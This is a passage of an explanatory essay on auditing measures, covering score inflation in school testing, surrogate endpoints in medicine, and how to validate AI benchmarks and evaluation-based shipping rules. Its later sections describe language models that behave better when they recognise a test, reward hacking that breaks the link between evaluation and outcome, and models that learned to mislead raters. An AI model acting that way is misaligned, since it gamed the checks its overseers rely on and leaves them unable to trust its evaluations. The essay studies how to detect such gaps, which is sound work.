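The researchers then looked for other explanations. Scores on the old test did tend to fall more in schools whose minority enrolment had grown, but enrolment in the typical school had changed by less than two percentage points, far too little to explain the overall fall. Pupils might also have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the current test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. This test didn't count either, so less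 effort should have lowered the scores, but the medians stayed within a month of the official ones. However, practice on the official test could have raised the later scores and hidden a loss of effort.

The two tests might also have covered different mathematics. The researchers wrote a new test that matched the content of the current one but used open-ended questions and other unfamiliar formats. They expected these formats to be harder for everyone, so they calibrated the new test against the current one in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high stakes but a different test. After that adjustment, pupils in the audited district still scored seven months lower in mathematics on the new test than on the current one.

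The reading results are harder to interpret. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, yet the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. This is possibly because reading scores on the current test had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate. On the researchers' own reading test, pupils scored three months lower than on the official one. In a preliminary check, a school's share of minority pupils was almost unrelated to its change on the old test, although the researchers had expected more inflation among lower-scoring minority pupils.

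### The Texas gains

A single anonymous district is weak evidence about a whole country, but Texas offered a much larger case. From 1994 the state tested reading and mathematics in most grades with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

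*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. NAEP, a federal programme, tests samples of pupils and is very hard to coach for. Trained outsiders give the test, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and nobody receives a score for an individual pupil or school. Texas teachers, by contrast, gave the state test to their own pupils. The state released the questions every year and then wrote new ones that closely resembled them.

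To compare tests with different scales, the researchers divided each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as the national gains. Texas did better in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, but gains on the state test were much larger.

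The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time preparing for the state test. Some pupils had also reached the top of the state test's scale, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. An official who relied on the state scores would have misjudged inequality as well as average achievement.

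Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with different testing systems, then used individual questions from the Texas test and NAEP to look for its source. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the larger gains on the state test. Differences in the skills tested and the format of the questions explained them in fourth grade, but not in eighth. The fourth-grade result is consistent with teachers concentrating on the skills and question types that the state used. Some of what an audit counts as inflation may therefore be real improvement in a narrower set of skills.

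### When a high correlation is compatible with inflation

In a smaller part of their study, Klein and colleagues gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-grade pupils in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others. But a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its averages on the other tests. The researchers warned that the 20 schools were not representative.

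Lorence's *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* repeated the comparison with more than 74,000 pupils in 258 schools in one metropolitan district. The district had also given a commercial test, the Stanford-9, which mattered little to its schools. In fifth grade, schools' averages on the state test and the Stanford-9 correlated at 0.81 in both reading and mathematics. Lorence concluded that the small sample had misled Klein and colleagues and that the Texas scores were more valid than their paper implied.

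This is a good reply to the result from the 20 schools, but it doesn't answer the NAEP comparison. Suppose three schools score 50, 60 and 70 on an audit test, and coaching adds 15 points to each school's state score. The state scores of 65, 75 and 85 correlate perfectly with the audit scores, even though each includes 15 points of inflation. A correlation at one point in time shows whether the test ranks schools in the right order, which is useful to know, but it can't show whether a rise in the average is real. Lorence says that he did not investigate that question. He adds that NAEP and state tests differ in content, difficulty and pupils' motivation, so their trends could diverge for reasons other than inflation.

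### Objections to audit tests

Richard Phelps is the sharpest critic of this research. The title of his 2010 article, *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, discovered that every American state was reporting above-average scores on national elementary school tests. Researchers usually blamed high stakes and teaching to the test, but Phelps thinks the real cause was cheating made possible by poor test security.

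His most important objection is that pupils do better on a test that counts, so a lower score on one that doesn't is no surprise. If pupils try less on the audit test, *Y* is lower and the audit understates what they know. But as Klein and colleagues point out, this should matter little for gains if effort stays about the same from year to year. If boredom lowers one pupil's score by 5 points in 1994 and another's by 5 in 1998, the change between those years is unaffected. This reply would fail if pupils were growing more bored with tests that didn't count, so an auditor who sees a falling audit score should check for that.

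The reply also helps less with the 1990 comparison between the district's two tests, which concerned score levels rather than gains. The evidence there is the parallel form, which Phelps uses to argue against the researchers. He asks why pupils did just as well on it without stakes if stakes motivate them, and what the study was about if the original test had no stakes. One answer is that the pressure fell on schools, whose results the district published. Eight-year-olds may have tried about equally hard on both forms while their teachers had strong reasons to prepare them for only one kind of test. Phelps has a stronger case when he complains that the researchers never identified the tests or described their content in detail, so nobody could repeat the study.

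He also asks why two separately written tests should agree at all, since states expect third-grade pupils to know different things. He quotes an estimate that one more correct answer on a test of this kind could move the median pupil by two to seven percentile points. At that rate, the district's 16-point gap in mathematics would be about two to eight questions, which a modest change in the curriculum might produce. The calibrated test is the best answer to this objection, because it matched the district's own test in content and the researchers had seen how pupils elsewhere did on both. An auditor who has only NAEP scores cannot adjust for differences between the tests in this way.

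To investigate the cause of the inflation, Phelps ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, on Cannell's figures for 20 states. Scores in states with high-stakes tests were about 6.5 percentage points less inflated than in other states, though the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Phelps calls the analysis crude. Nearly all the inflated tests in Cannell's data carried no formal penalties, but administrators could advertise the scores as evidence of their own performance, and the dispute is partly about whether that incentive should count as a stake.

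An audit test can't settle this dispute, because leaked questions and months of coaching can produce the same gap between two scores. An institution that finds inflation therefore has to investigate the cause before choosing a remedy. Better security stops leaks, but not coaching by a teacher who has legitimately studied ten years of published questions.

### Teacher pay in Kenya and India

Differences between states could have many explanations, since states that adopt high stakes also differ in other ways from those that don't. Randomised trials remove most of this problem. If chance alone decides which schools offer rewards, later differences between the two groups are probably due to the rewards.

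*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 50 schools picked at random, a charity offered teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets if their pupils did well on the district's exams. The prizes were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. The charity also set its own exams in all 100 schools, and no prizes depended on those.

By the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than the others on the district exams. The difference on the charity's exams was close to zero. But the estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the two effects is not statistically significant, so on its own this would be fairly weak evidence of score inflation.

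Glewwe and colleagues also measured what teachers did, which strengthens the case. Schools held more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were no more likely to turn up to work or set homework. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, though pupils' reports showed no difference. Pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned some exam technique. The gains on the prize formula disappeared once the programme ended.

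About two thirds of the improvement in that formula came from more enrolled pupils taking the exams, rather than from higher scores. So that teachers wouldn't discourage weak pupils from taking the exams, the charity gave absent pupils a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects. A pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25, so teachers could raise the school's average by persuading enrolled pupils to show up. The dropout rate did not change.

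A larger trial in India had much better results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, compared 200 rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh whose teachers could earn bonuses with 100 schools whose teachers could not. In half of the 200 schools the bonuses went to individual teachers, and in the other half to the teachers as a group. The bonus depended on how much pupils improved on independently run tests of mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although no bonus depended on either subject.

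The science test shows that teachers had not raised the rewarded scores by neglecting everything else, though it does not directly check the gains in mathematics. The mathematics and language tests give more direct evidence, because some of their questions resembled textbook exercises and others tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds. This mix of questions may help explain why India's results differ from Kenya's, since drilling one format would have earned an Indian teacher less. But the two programmes differed in too many other ways for anyone to be sure.

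### Real gains behind unreliable scores

In the United States, accountability has also raised scores on tests without stakes. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, estimate that the No Child Left Behind Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.22 standard deviations by 2007. This is a substantial gain for a national policy, on a test that teachers had little reason to coach for. Scores on state tests could still have been inflated.

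In 2015 a court convicted eleven Atlanta educators over a conspiracy to alter pupils' answers on state tests. Commentators treated the scandal as a textbook case of Campbell's law. But Aldeman, in *Campbell’s Law, Cheating, and Atlanta’s NAEP Score Gains*, points out that under the superintendent at the centre of the scandal, Atlanta tied for the largest gains in eighth-grade reading on NAEP and led by a wide margin in eighth-grade mathematics. Its gains were larger than those of New York, the average large city and Georgia as a whole.

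The cheating made Atlanta's state scores almost worthless as evidence, but it did not show that pupils had learned nothing. Without NAEP, an observer who discovered the altered answers might reasonably have concluded that the whole improvement was invented. NAEP showed that some of the gains were real, but not what caused them. They may have come from better teaching or from a change in the city's population. An auditor would have to check for a population change, as Koretz and colleagues did in their district.

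### Building the audit into the main test

NAEP has serious limitations as an audit test. It covers only some grades and subjects, and the government doesn't give it every year. It also produces no results for individual schools, so it could not have identified the five schools in the 1991 study whose scores were a year or more too high. To deal with these limitations, Koretz and the Dutch researcher Anton Béguin proposed self-monitoring tests in 2010.

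A self-monitoring test consists mostly of the usual questions, plus a smaller number of audit questions that test the same material but avoid the features pupils could have practised. For instance, if the usual question about the slope of a line always shows a graph, an audit question might give a table of values. Pupils who understand slope should be able to answer both. If a school's pupils do much better on the familiar version, but pupils elsewhere find the two about equally hard, coaching is a likely explanation.

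Pupils answer both kinds of questions in one sitting and don't know which are which, so they have no reason to try less on the audit questions. This largely removes the objection about effort. The test's designers can also match each audit question to a familiar one, which reduces the problem of comparing tests with different content. Every school that takes the main test also gets an audit.

But unfamiliar questions may simply be harder. Suppose pupils answer 70 percent of the familiar questions correctly and 58 percent of the audit questions, a gap of 12 points. If pupils who had received no special preparation would score 70 and 65 percent, a gap of 5 points, only the other 7 points are evidence of coaching. The designers therefore need a comparison group, or several years of results on both kinds of questions. They also need a supply of new audit questions, because teachers will start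 to prepare pupils for any that are repeated every year.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reported the first three pilots, which used New York State mathematics tests. The results were consistent with score inflation. They suggest that the method can work inside a real state test, but the pilots provide much less evidence than the audits that used NAEP.

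### Auditing what a language model can do

For an AI developer, a public benchmark is rather like a state test. Developers know what is on it, and a better score attracts customers. An audit would use similar tasks that no developer had reason to prepare for.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came close to this in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports how models did on tasks from Epoch's own work, which its staff graded by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

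Phelps's question applies here too. Research work and benchmark questions may require different skills, so GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores aren't necessarily the more inflated of the two. Epoch found that models often relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings, and a benchmark with short, well-defined questions would hardly test for either. Koretz and colleagues could calibrate their new test in districts that hadn't prepared for the official one. To do the same, an AI evaluator would need models whose developers had paid no attention to benchmarks, and few, if any, frontier models fit that description. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a model to do research, because the 17-point gap is a good reason not to rely on the index alone either way.

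Grading by hand was also important. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so using a model to grade the audit could introduce a new error.

### Auditing how a language model behaves

Researchers can apply the same method to unwanted behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

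This impressive result is a gain on a set of measures. A lower score for deception is good evidence of a more honest model if it also appears on tests of deception that played no part in the search, preferably with different situations and a different grader. The improvement would normally shrink somewhat on such tests even if nothing had gone wrong, because luck usually accounts for part of the best score among many methods. If the improvement nearly vanished, a more likely explanation than luck would be that the method had exploited peculiarities of the original test.

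A large gain on a good audit test would be reassuring in a school, but it is less so for a language model because of evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Pupils who take NAEP also know they are being tested, but this does little harm, since they can't gain the ability to solve equations just for the hour of the exam. The main danger is that they don't try, which makes the audit score too low. Good behaviour is different, because a model that would otherwise deceive people can refrain when it detects signs of a test. Its audit score can therefore be too high.

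The equation shows why a second test may not reveal the problem. Let *S* be the extra good behaviour that a model shows only when it recognises a test. If the model recognises both tests equally well, *M* = *G* + *S* + *X* and *A* = *G* + *S* + *Y*, and the difference between the gains is still Δ*X* − Δ*Y* because *S* cancels out along with *G*. Suppose a new model improves by 10 points on the main evaluation and by 9 on a fresh audit. Its behaviour outside tests may have improved by only 1 point, with a rise in *S* adding 8 points to both gains, whereas in a school we would conclude from the same results that nearly all of the gain was real. Adding unfamiliar questions to the main evaluation would not help either if the model could still tell that it was being tested.

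*S* can be roughly estimated from peralice's small experiment, though not directly from the latest published figure, 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. When the prompt labelled the task as coming from a benchmark, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 46 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1. Without that label, the improvement was 23 points. An evaluator whose tests were all as obvious as the labelled ones would have reported twice the improvement found in the unlabelled runs.

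Even the 23-point figure may be too high, because a model can suspect it is being tested without a label. The factor of two may also not hold in other environments. But an auditor can still use the design by keeping the task fixed and varying how much it looks like a test. If behaviour improves as the signs of a test become more obvious, the auditor has found an error that a fresh set of equally obvious tests would have missed.

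## Checking that changes in a measure predict changes in the outcome

An audit test can show whether a past gain was real, but a regulator judging a new drug has to predict whether patients will live longer. So far, the company has shown only that the drug improves a blood value. A developer about to release a new version of a language model is in much the same position. The best method in medicine is to check, across many earlier treatments, whether effects on the measure predicted effects on the outcome. Statisticians first tried to validate surrogates within a single trial, but this fell short for reasons that also apply to the usual ways of validating AI evaluations.

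### Prentice's criteria

In the 1980s researchers commonly called a measure a surrogate if it was easy to collect and correlated well with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment a patient receives, *M* the measure and *G* the outcome, and write *f*(*G* | *Z*) for the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive *Z*. The definition is then

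*f*(*M* | *Z*) = *f*(*M*) if and only if *f*(*G* | *Z*) = *f*(*G*).

In words, the treatment leaves the measure unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so statisticians usually check four criteria instead:

- The treatment changes the measure: *f*(*M* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*M*).
- The treatment changes the outcome: *f*(*G* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*G*).
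- The measure predicts the outcome: *f*(*G* | *M*) ≠ *f*(*G*).
- The measure fully captures the treatment's effect: *f*(*G* | *M*, *Z*) = *f*(*G* | *M*). If we already know a patient's measure, learning which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome.

A correlation across patients shows only that the measure predicts the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues remark in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000) that any sensible surrogate will pass that test. Capturing the treatment's full effect on the outcome is much more demanding. Suppose each extra point on the measure goes with exactly one more month of life, both among untreated patients and among treated ones, but treated patients live 15 months less than untreated patients with the same score. The correlation within each group is perfect, yet a treatment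 that adds 10 points shortens life by 5 months.

Prentice's own example shows why full capture is hard to achieve. The National Cancer Institute wanted to judge breast cancer screening without waiting years for deaths, and researchers were considering diagnoses of "advanced" cancer as a surrogate. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that, among women inside it, those who had been screened were as likely to die as those who had not. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet.

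Prentice also stressed that a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking is a reasonable measure for judging an educational programme to prevent lung cancer, but it would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent it.

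A single trial can rarely establish full capture. Investigators have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after they adjust for the measure, and a small trial may simply fail to detect one. One proposal from 1992 was to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the measure explains. When Buyse and colleagues calculated this for two large ovarian cancer trials, with time to progression as the measure and survival as the outcome, they got 134 percent, with a margin of error from 73 to 195. In a trial of interferon for age-related loss of vision, it was 61 percent, with a margin from −19 to 141. The criteria also require clear evidence that the treatment affects the outcome, and investigators who have that evidence no longer need a surrogate for the treatment they tested.

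### The surrogate paradox

Even with full capture, an improvement in the measure doesn't guarantee an improvement in the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) show this with an artificial set of 1,000 patients in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. In the table, the outcome is recovery.

| Level of the measure | Patients who recover, treated or not | Number untreated | Number treated |
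|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Middle | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| High | 80% | 150 | 250 |

A patient's chance of recovery depends only on the level of the measure, so the measure fully captures the effect of treatment. The treatment moves patients from the middle towards the high and low ends. A company that counted patients at the high level would report that their share rose from 30 to 50 percent, but 280 of the 500 patients in each group recover.

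A treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the measure on average and a better measure improves the outcome on average. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can happen even with measures that meet several of the formal definitions of a surrogate.

One cause of the paradox is that a drug does harm outside the measure, as the antiarrhythmic drugs did. But the paradox can also arise without such harm. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. In the first kind, a drug raises the measure by 10 points, but the measure has no effect on how long they live. In the second kind, the drug lowers the measure by 4 points, and each point on the measure adds 5 days of life. On average, the drug raises the measure by (10 − 4) / 2 = 3 points, and each point adds (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 days. Multiplying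 the two averages predicts a gain of 7.5 days, but the actual average effect is (0 − 20) / 2, a loss of 10 days.

The same could happen with a language model. A training method might make the model more candid in the many conversations where little depends on the answer, and slightly less candid in the few where people rely on it heavily. A test suite that averaged over all conversations would show an improvement.

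*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that rule out the paradox and that, unusually, investigators can test with observed data. In practice, though, medicine has relied more on collecting many trials and checking whether changes in the measure predicted changes in the outcome.

### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues changed the unit of analysis from the patient to the trial. Their method has two stages. For each trial *i*, investigators estimate the treatment's effect on the measure, *α*ᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, *β*ᵢ. They then examine how well the first predicts the second across all the trials. If we ignore differences between the trials' control groups, the strength of the relationship is the squared correlation

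*R*² = Cov(*α*, *β*)² / (Var(*α*) × Var(*β*)).

*R*² is a standard summary of trial-level validity, the degree to which an intervention's effect on a measure predicts its effect on the outcome. If *R*² is 1, the trials lie exactly on a straight line, and we can work out a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the measure. If *R*² is 0, the measure doesn't help us make a straight-line prediction of the outcome effect.

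The ovarian cancer data show why one trial, however large, isn't enough. In the two large trials, time to progression and survival had a correlation of 0.94 across patients after adjustment for treatment. The treatment's effect on survival was about 0.65 times its effect on time to progression, both on a logarithmic scale. We can't rely on that ratio to predict the next drug's effect on survival, because it comes from a single pair of effects, and we can always draw a straight line through the origin and one point. Even the four trials available were too few, so Buyse and colleagues split the two larger ones by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units with between 2 and 274 patients each. They also argue that variety is useful, because if the relationship stays the same across different patients, study designs and treatment regimens, an investigator has more reason to expect it to hold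 next time.

An evaluator can't use Prentice's criteria to avoid this work. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Mårten Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, proves that the two kinds of validity are independent. In the paper's example, every treatment raises the measure by 1 or 2 points, and in either case is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome by 1 unit. Each point on the measure might add half a unit to the outcome in one trial and subtract a whole unit in another. Prentice's criteria hold within every trial, but the next treatment's effect on the measure doesn't predict whether it will help or harm. Conversely, a measure can be too noisy to capture a treatment's effect on individual patients, yet its average change can match the outcome's in every trial.

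*R*² is hard to use when deciding about one drug. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes using the smallest effect on the measure that would let investigators predict a real effect on the outcome. Suppose past trials suggest that each extra month without progression adds half a month of survival, but predictions for a new drug can be wrong by 2 months in either direction. A drug that delays progression by 3 months has a predicted survival benefit of 1.5 months, but it could still shorten survival slightly. It would need to delay progression by more than 4 months for the whole range of predicted survival effects to be above zero. A weak relationship between the two effects raises this threshold, sometimes beyond anything a drug could achieve.

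### How well surrogates have predicted outcomes

Blood pressure has an unusually strong record as a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* treats it as validated, based on 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* describes one exception, a trial in which aliskiren lowered blood pressure and reduced protein in the urine, another common surrogate, but increased the risk of stroke.

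Ciani, Manyara and Taylor (2022) report in *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints* that regulators in the United States and Europe also accept the amount of HIV in the blood as a surrogate for the development of AIDS. The CD4 cell count helped doctors monitor the disease but had only limited value as a surrogate, as in the zidovudine trial.

Other surrogates have much narrower support. Statins slow the thickening of the neck arteries and also prevent heart attacks. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* reviews the evidence from statin trials and finds that thickness meets the first three of Prentice's criteria. Only one published study allowed a check of the fourth, full capture, and that study didn't test a statin. According to the review, using the measure for other kinds of drug would need further analysis. In cancer,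 the link between progression and survival varies with the treatment. For checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* gives a correlation of only 0.42 between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.81. Measuring progression seems to miss the drugs' longer-term benefits.

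Surrogates have a mixed record of predicting clinical outcomes across cardiovascular trials. Between 1990 and 2011, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA* published 220 cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as the primary endpoint. In 157 of them (71 percent), the trial met that endpoint. Only 59 of the 220 led to a later trial that measured clinical outcomes. These later trials confirmed 24 positive surrogate results and failed to confirm 20 others. A treatment that had failed on the surrogate later showed a clinical benefit in only three cases.

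These figures suggest that cardiovascular surrogates are better at ruling treatments out than at showing that they work. But few sponsors pay for a large trial after a small one has failed, so researchers would seldom discover missed benefits like that of interferon gamma. The 59 treatments also weren't a random sample, and nobody knows how the other 161 would have done.

Surrogates can also exaggerate the size of a real benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials that use a surrogate as the primary outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40 percent. It also describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that American and European regulators approved in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, combined analyses and a six-year trial of 4,447 patients showed no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure.

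### Deciding which changes to a language model need a live test

Some surrogates in medicine are now the output of an AI model. Researchers can train a model to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, then estimate a treatment's effect by comparing the predictions before and after it. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, point out that besides accurate predictions, this requires the treatment to change the risk of heart failure in a way that shows up in the recording. Testing that requires observing outcomes in treated patients. They suggest collecting a small number of real outcomes and using them to correct the estimate.

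Developers who use one language model to judge another's answers have the same problem, because a score can predict an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. They usually check that the judge agrees with people about individual answers, or that a benchmark ranks models as users do. Schultzberg points out that neither check shows whether a *change* in the evaluation score predicts a change in outcomes for users. That question is about the effects of interventions, such as a new prompt, a different search method or a replacement model, so Schultzberg treats each intervention as Buyse and colleagues treated a trial.

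The outcome comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the old or the new version and compares the results. A/B tests are slow and expose people to changes that may be bad, so a company would like to skip them when an evaluation is informative enough. Schultzberg's rule sets an acceptable risk of error, such as 10 percent, and sorts each change into one of three groups:

- Ship it without an A/B test if, given its evaluation result, the probability that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10 percent.
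- Kill it, meaning abandon it, if the probability that it improves the outcome is at most 10 percent.
- Otherwise, run the A/B test.

Schultzberg illustrates the rule with an invented customer support agent. The evaluation is the percentage of replies that a judge marks as resolving the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome is the percentage of problems resolved with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days. Past changes moved the evaluation by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and moved the outcome by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared correlation between the true effects on the two measures is 0.6, and each evaluation result has a standard error of 1 point.

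If both kinds of effect follow a joint normal distribution, the predicted effect on the outcome for a change that scores *x* on the evaluation is

0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of about 0.216 around that prediction. At *x* = 2.94 the prediction is a gain of 0.277 points, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable falls that far below its mean 10 percent of the time, so 2.94 points is the shipping threshold. The corresponding threshold for killing a change is −3.02. A 2-point improvement may look convincing, but there is still about a 19 percent chance that it does no good or does harm, so the company has to test it.

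The rule approves about 14 percent of changes and rejects 6 percent without an A/B test. The remaining 80 percent still need one, so even a fairly strong relationship eliminates only a fifth of the experiments. The table shows how this share depends on the squared correlation at the same 10 percent risk.

| Squared correlation | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
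| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

A company has to estimate the relationship from its own records, which contain random error. In the example, this error in past evaluations and A/B tests would reduce the observed squared correlation from 0.6 to 0.24, so a weak correlation in the raw records doesn't prove that the evaluation is useless. Schultzberg corrects for the error by subtracting its known variance. The correction can go badly wrong if the errors in the two measurements are related, for instance because the company scored the same conversations for both. In one such simulation, a true value of 0.6 appeared as 0.98.

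The number of past changes also affects how reliable the rule is. Schultzberg simulated companies that set a 5 percent risk. When they estimated the rule from 100 past changes, one company in five ended up with a rule that exceeded that risk, compared with 6 percent when they had 400.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

Random error shrinks as a company runs more test questions, but bias in the judge doesn't. Suppose the old support agent resolves 63 percent of problems and the new one 65 percent, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90 percent of the old agent's good replies and 5 percent of its bad ones. If the judge is equally accurate on the new agent, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

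Now suppose the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good reply from the new agent, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. The pass rates are

old: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent
new: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent.

The judge reports a loss of 0.25 points. With more test questions, the company would only become more certain of the wrong answer.

The opposite error is more worrying for safety. If the new agent's true rate had fallen to 61 percent but the judge was 3 points more likely to pass its good replies, the judge's scores would show a small gain. Training can cause this error because it favours whatever style the raters like. A company can look for it by having people label samples from both versions and measuring the judge's accuracy on each. This works for customer support, where people can usually find out whether the problem went away. It works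 less well when training has also made wrong answers more convincing to people, as happened in the 2024 experiment on models that learned to mislead their raters.

### Mixing different kinds of change

Schultzberg shows that an invalid evaluation can look valid if a company combines every change it has ever made to get enough data. Suppose prompt changes tend to lower both the evaluation score and the outcome by about 3 points, while model replacements tend to raise both by about 3. Suppose also that within each group, changes with higher scores don't tend to have better outcomes. If we plot the two groups together, one cluster of points is at the lower left and the other is at the upper right, and with the spread in Schultzberg's example, the squared correlation is 0.81. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between prompt changes and model replacements, which the company could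 already tell apart without the evaluation.

In a simulation, the evaluation was informative for one group (a squared correlation of 0.72) and almost useless for the other (0.02). Combining the groups gave 0.27, which doesn't describe either one. When Schultzberg applied the combined rule to the group where the evaluation was almost useless, 10.6 percent of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, though the rule was supposed to guarantee a maximum of 5 percent. A rule estimated from that group alone would have sent every change to an A/B test.

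Schultzberg calls validating benchmarks across different models the extreme case of this mistake. Large, recent models do better than small, old ones on nearly everything, so almost any benchmark will correlate with almost any outcome across a wide enough range of models. That correlation is very little evidence that a small benchmark gain from the latest round of training improves the outcome. The remedy is to define the classes of change before looking at the results and estimate the relationship separately for each class.

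### Why outcome data vanish, and how random audits restore them

Once a company uses the rule, it ships changes that score above the threshold without running A/B tests on them, so it stops learning about the decisions whose risk the rule is meant to limit. It still collects outcomes for changes with middling evaluation results, but Schultzberg proves that these data are compatible with any failure rate among the shipped changes, from 0 to 100 percent.

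In a simulation of reward hacking, larger evaluation gains at first mean better outcomes. Then the relationship shifts, and beyond a true gain of 2 points, further improvement in the evaluation makes the outcome worse. The company considers 150 changes in each period and ships about 19. After the shift, 31 percent of the shipped changes fail to improve the outcome, three times the promised maximum. A monitor that uses the remaining A/B tests detects the shift in only 1.7 percent of runs.

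The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the shipped changes anyway. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of its shipped changes, it detected the break in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. Failed changes over the rest of the simulation fell from 59 to 23. Random selection is essential, because the company would learn little about the other changes if it audited only those that already look suspicious. The audits needn't delay releases, since the company can release a change to most users while a small share stay on the old version.

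Medicine has a similar gap in its records. Most of the 220 cardiovascular trials had no follow-up outcome trial, and sponsors chose which treatments got one. If they had chosen at random, even a few dozen follow-up trials would have given an unbiased estimate of how often a positive surrogate result was right.

### A trial on headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised experiments on its headlines. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 experiments, each comparing two headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked.

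Both quantities were fairly precise, but the squared correlation between the effects was only 0.023 after correction for noise. At a 10 percent risk, a headline would have needed to improve its rating by 134 points on a 0 to 100 scale to qualify for shipping. No headline qualified, so under the rule every change went to an A/B test.

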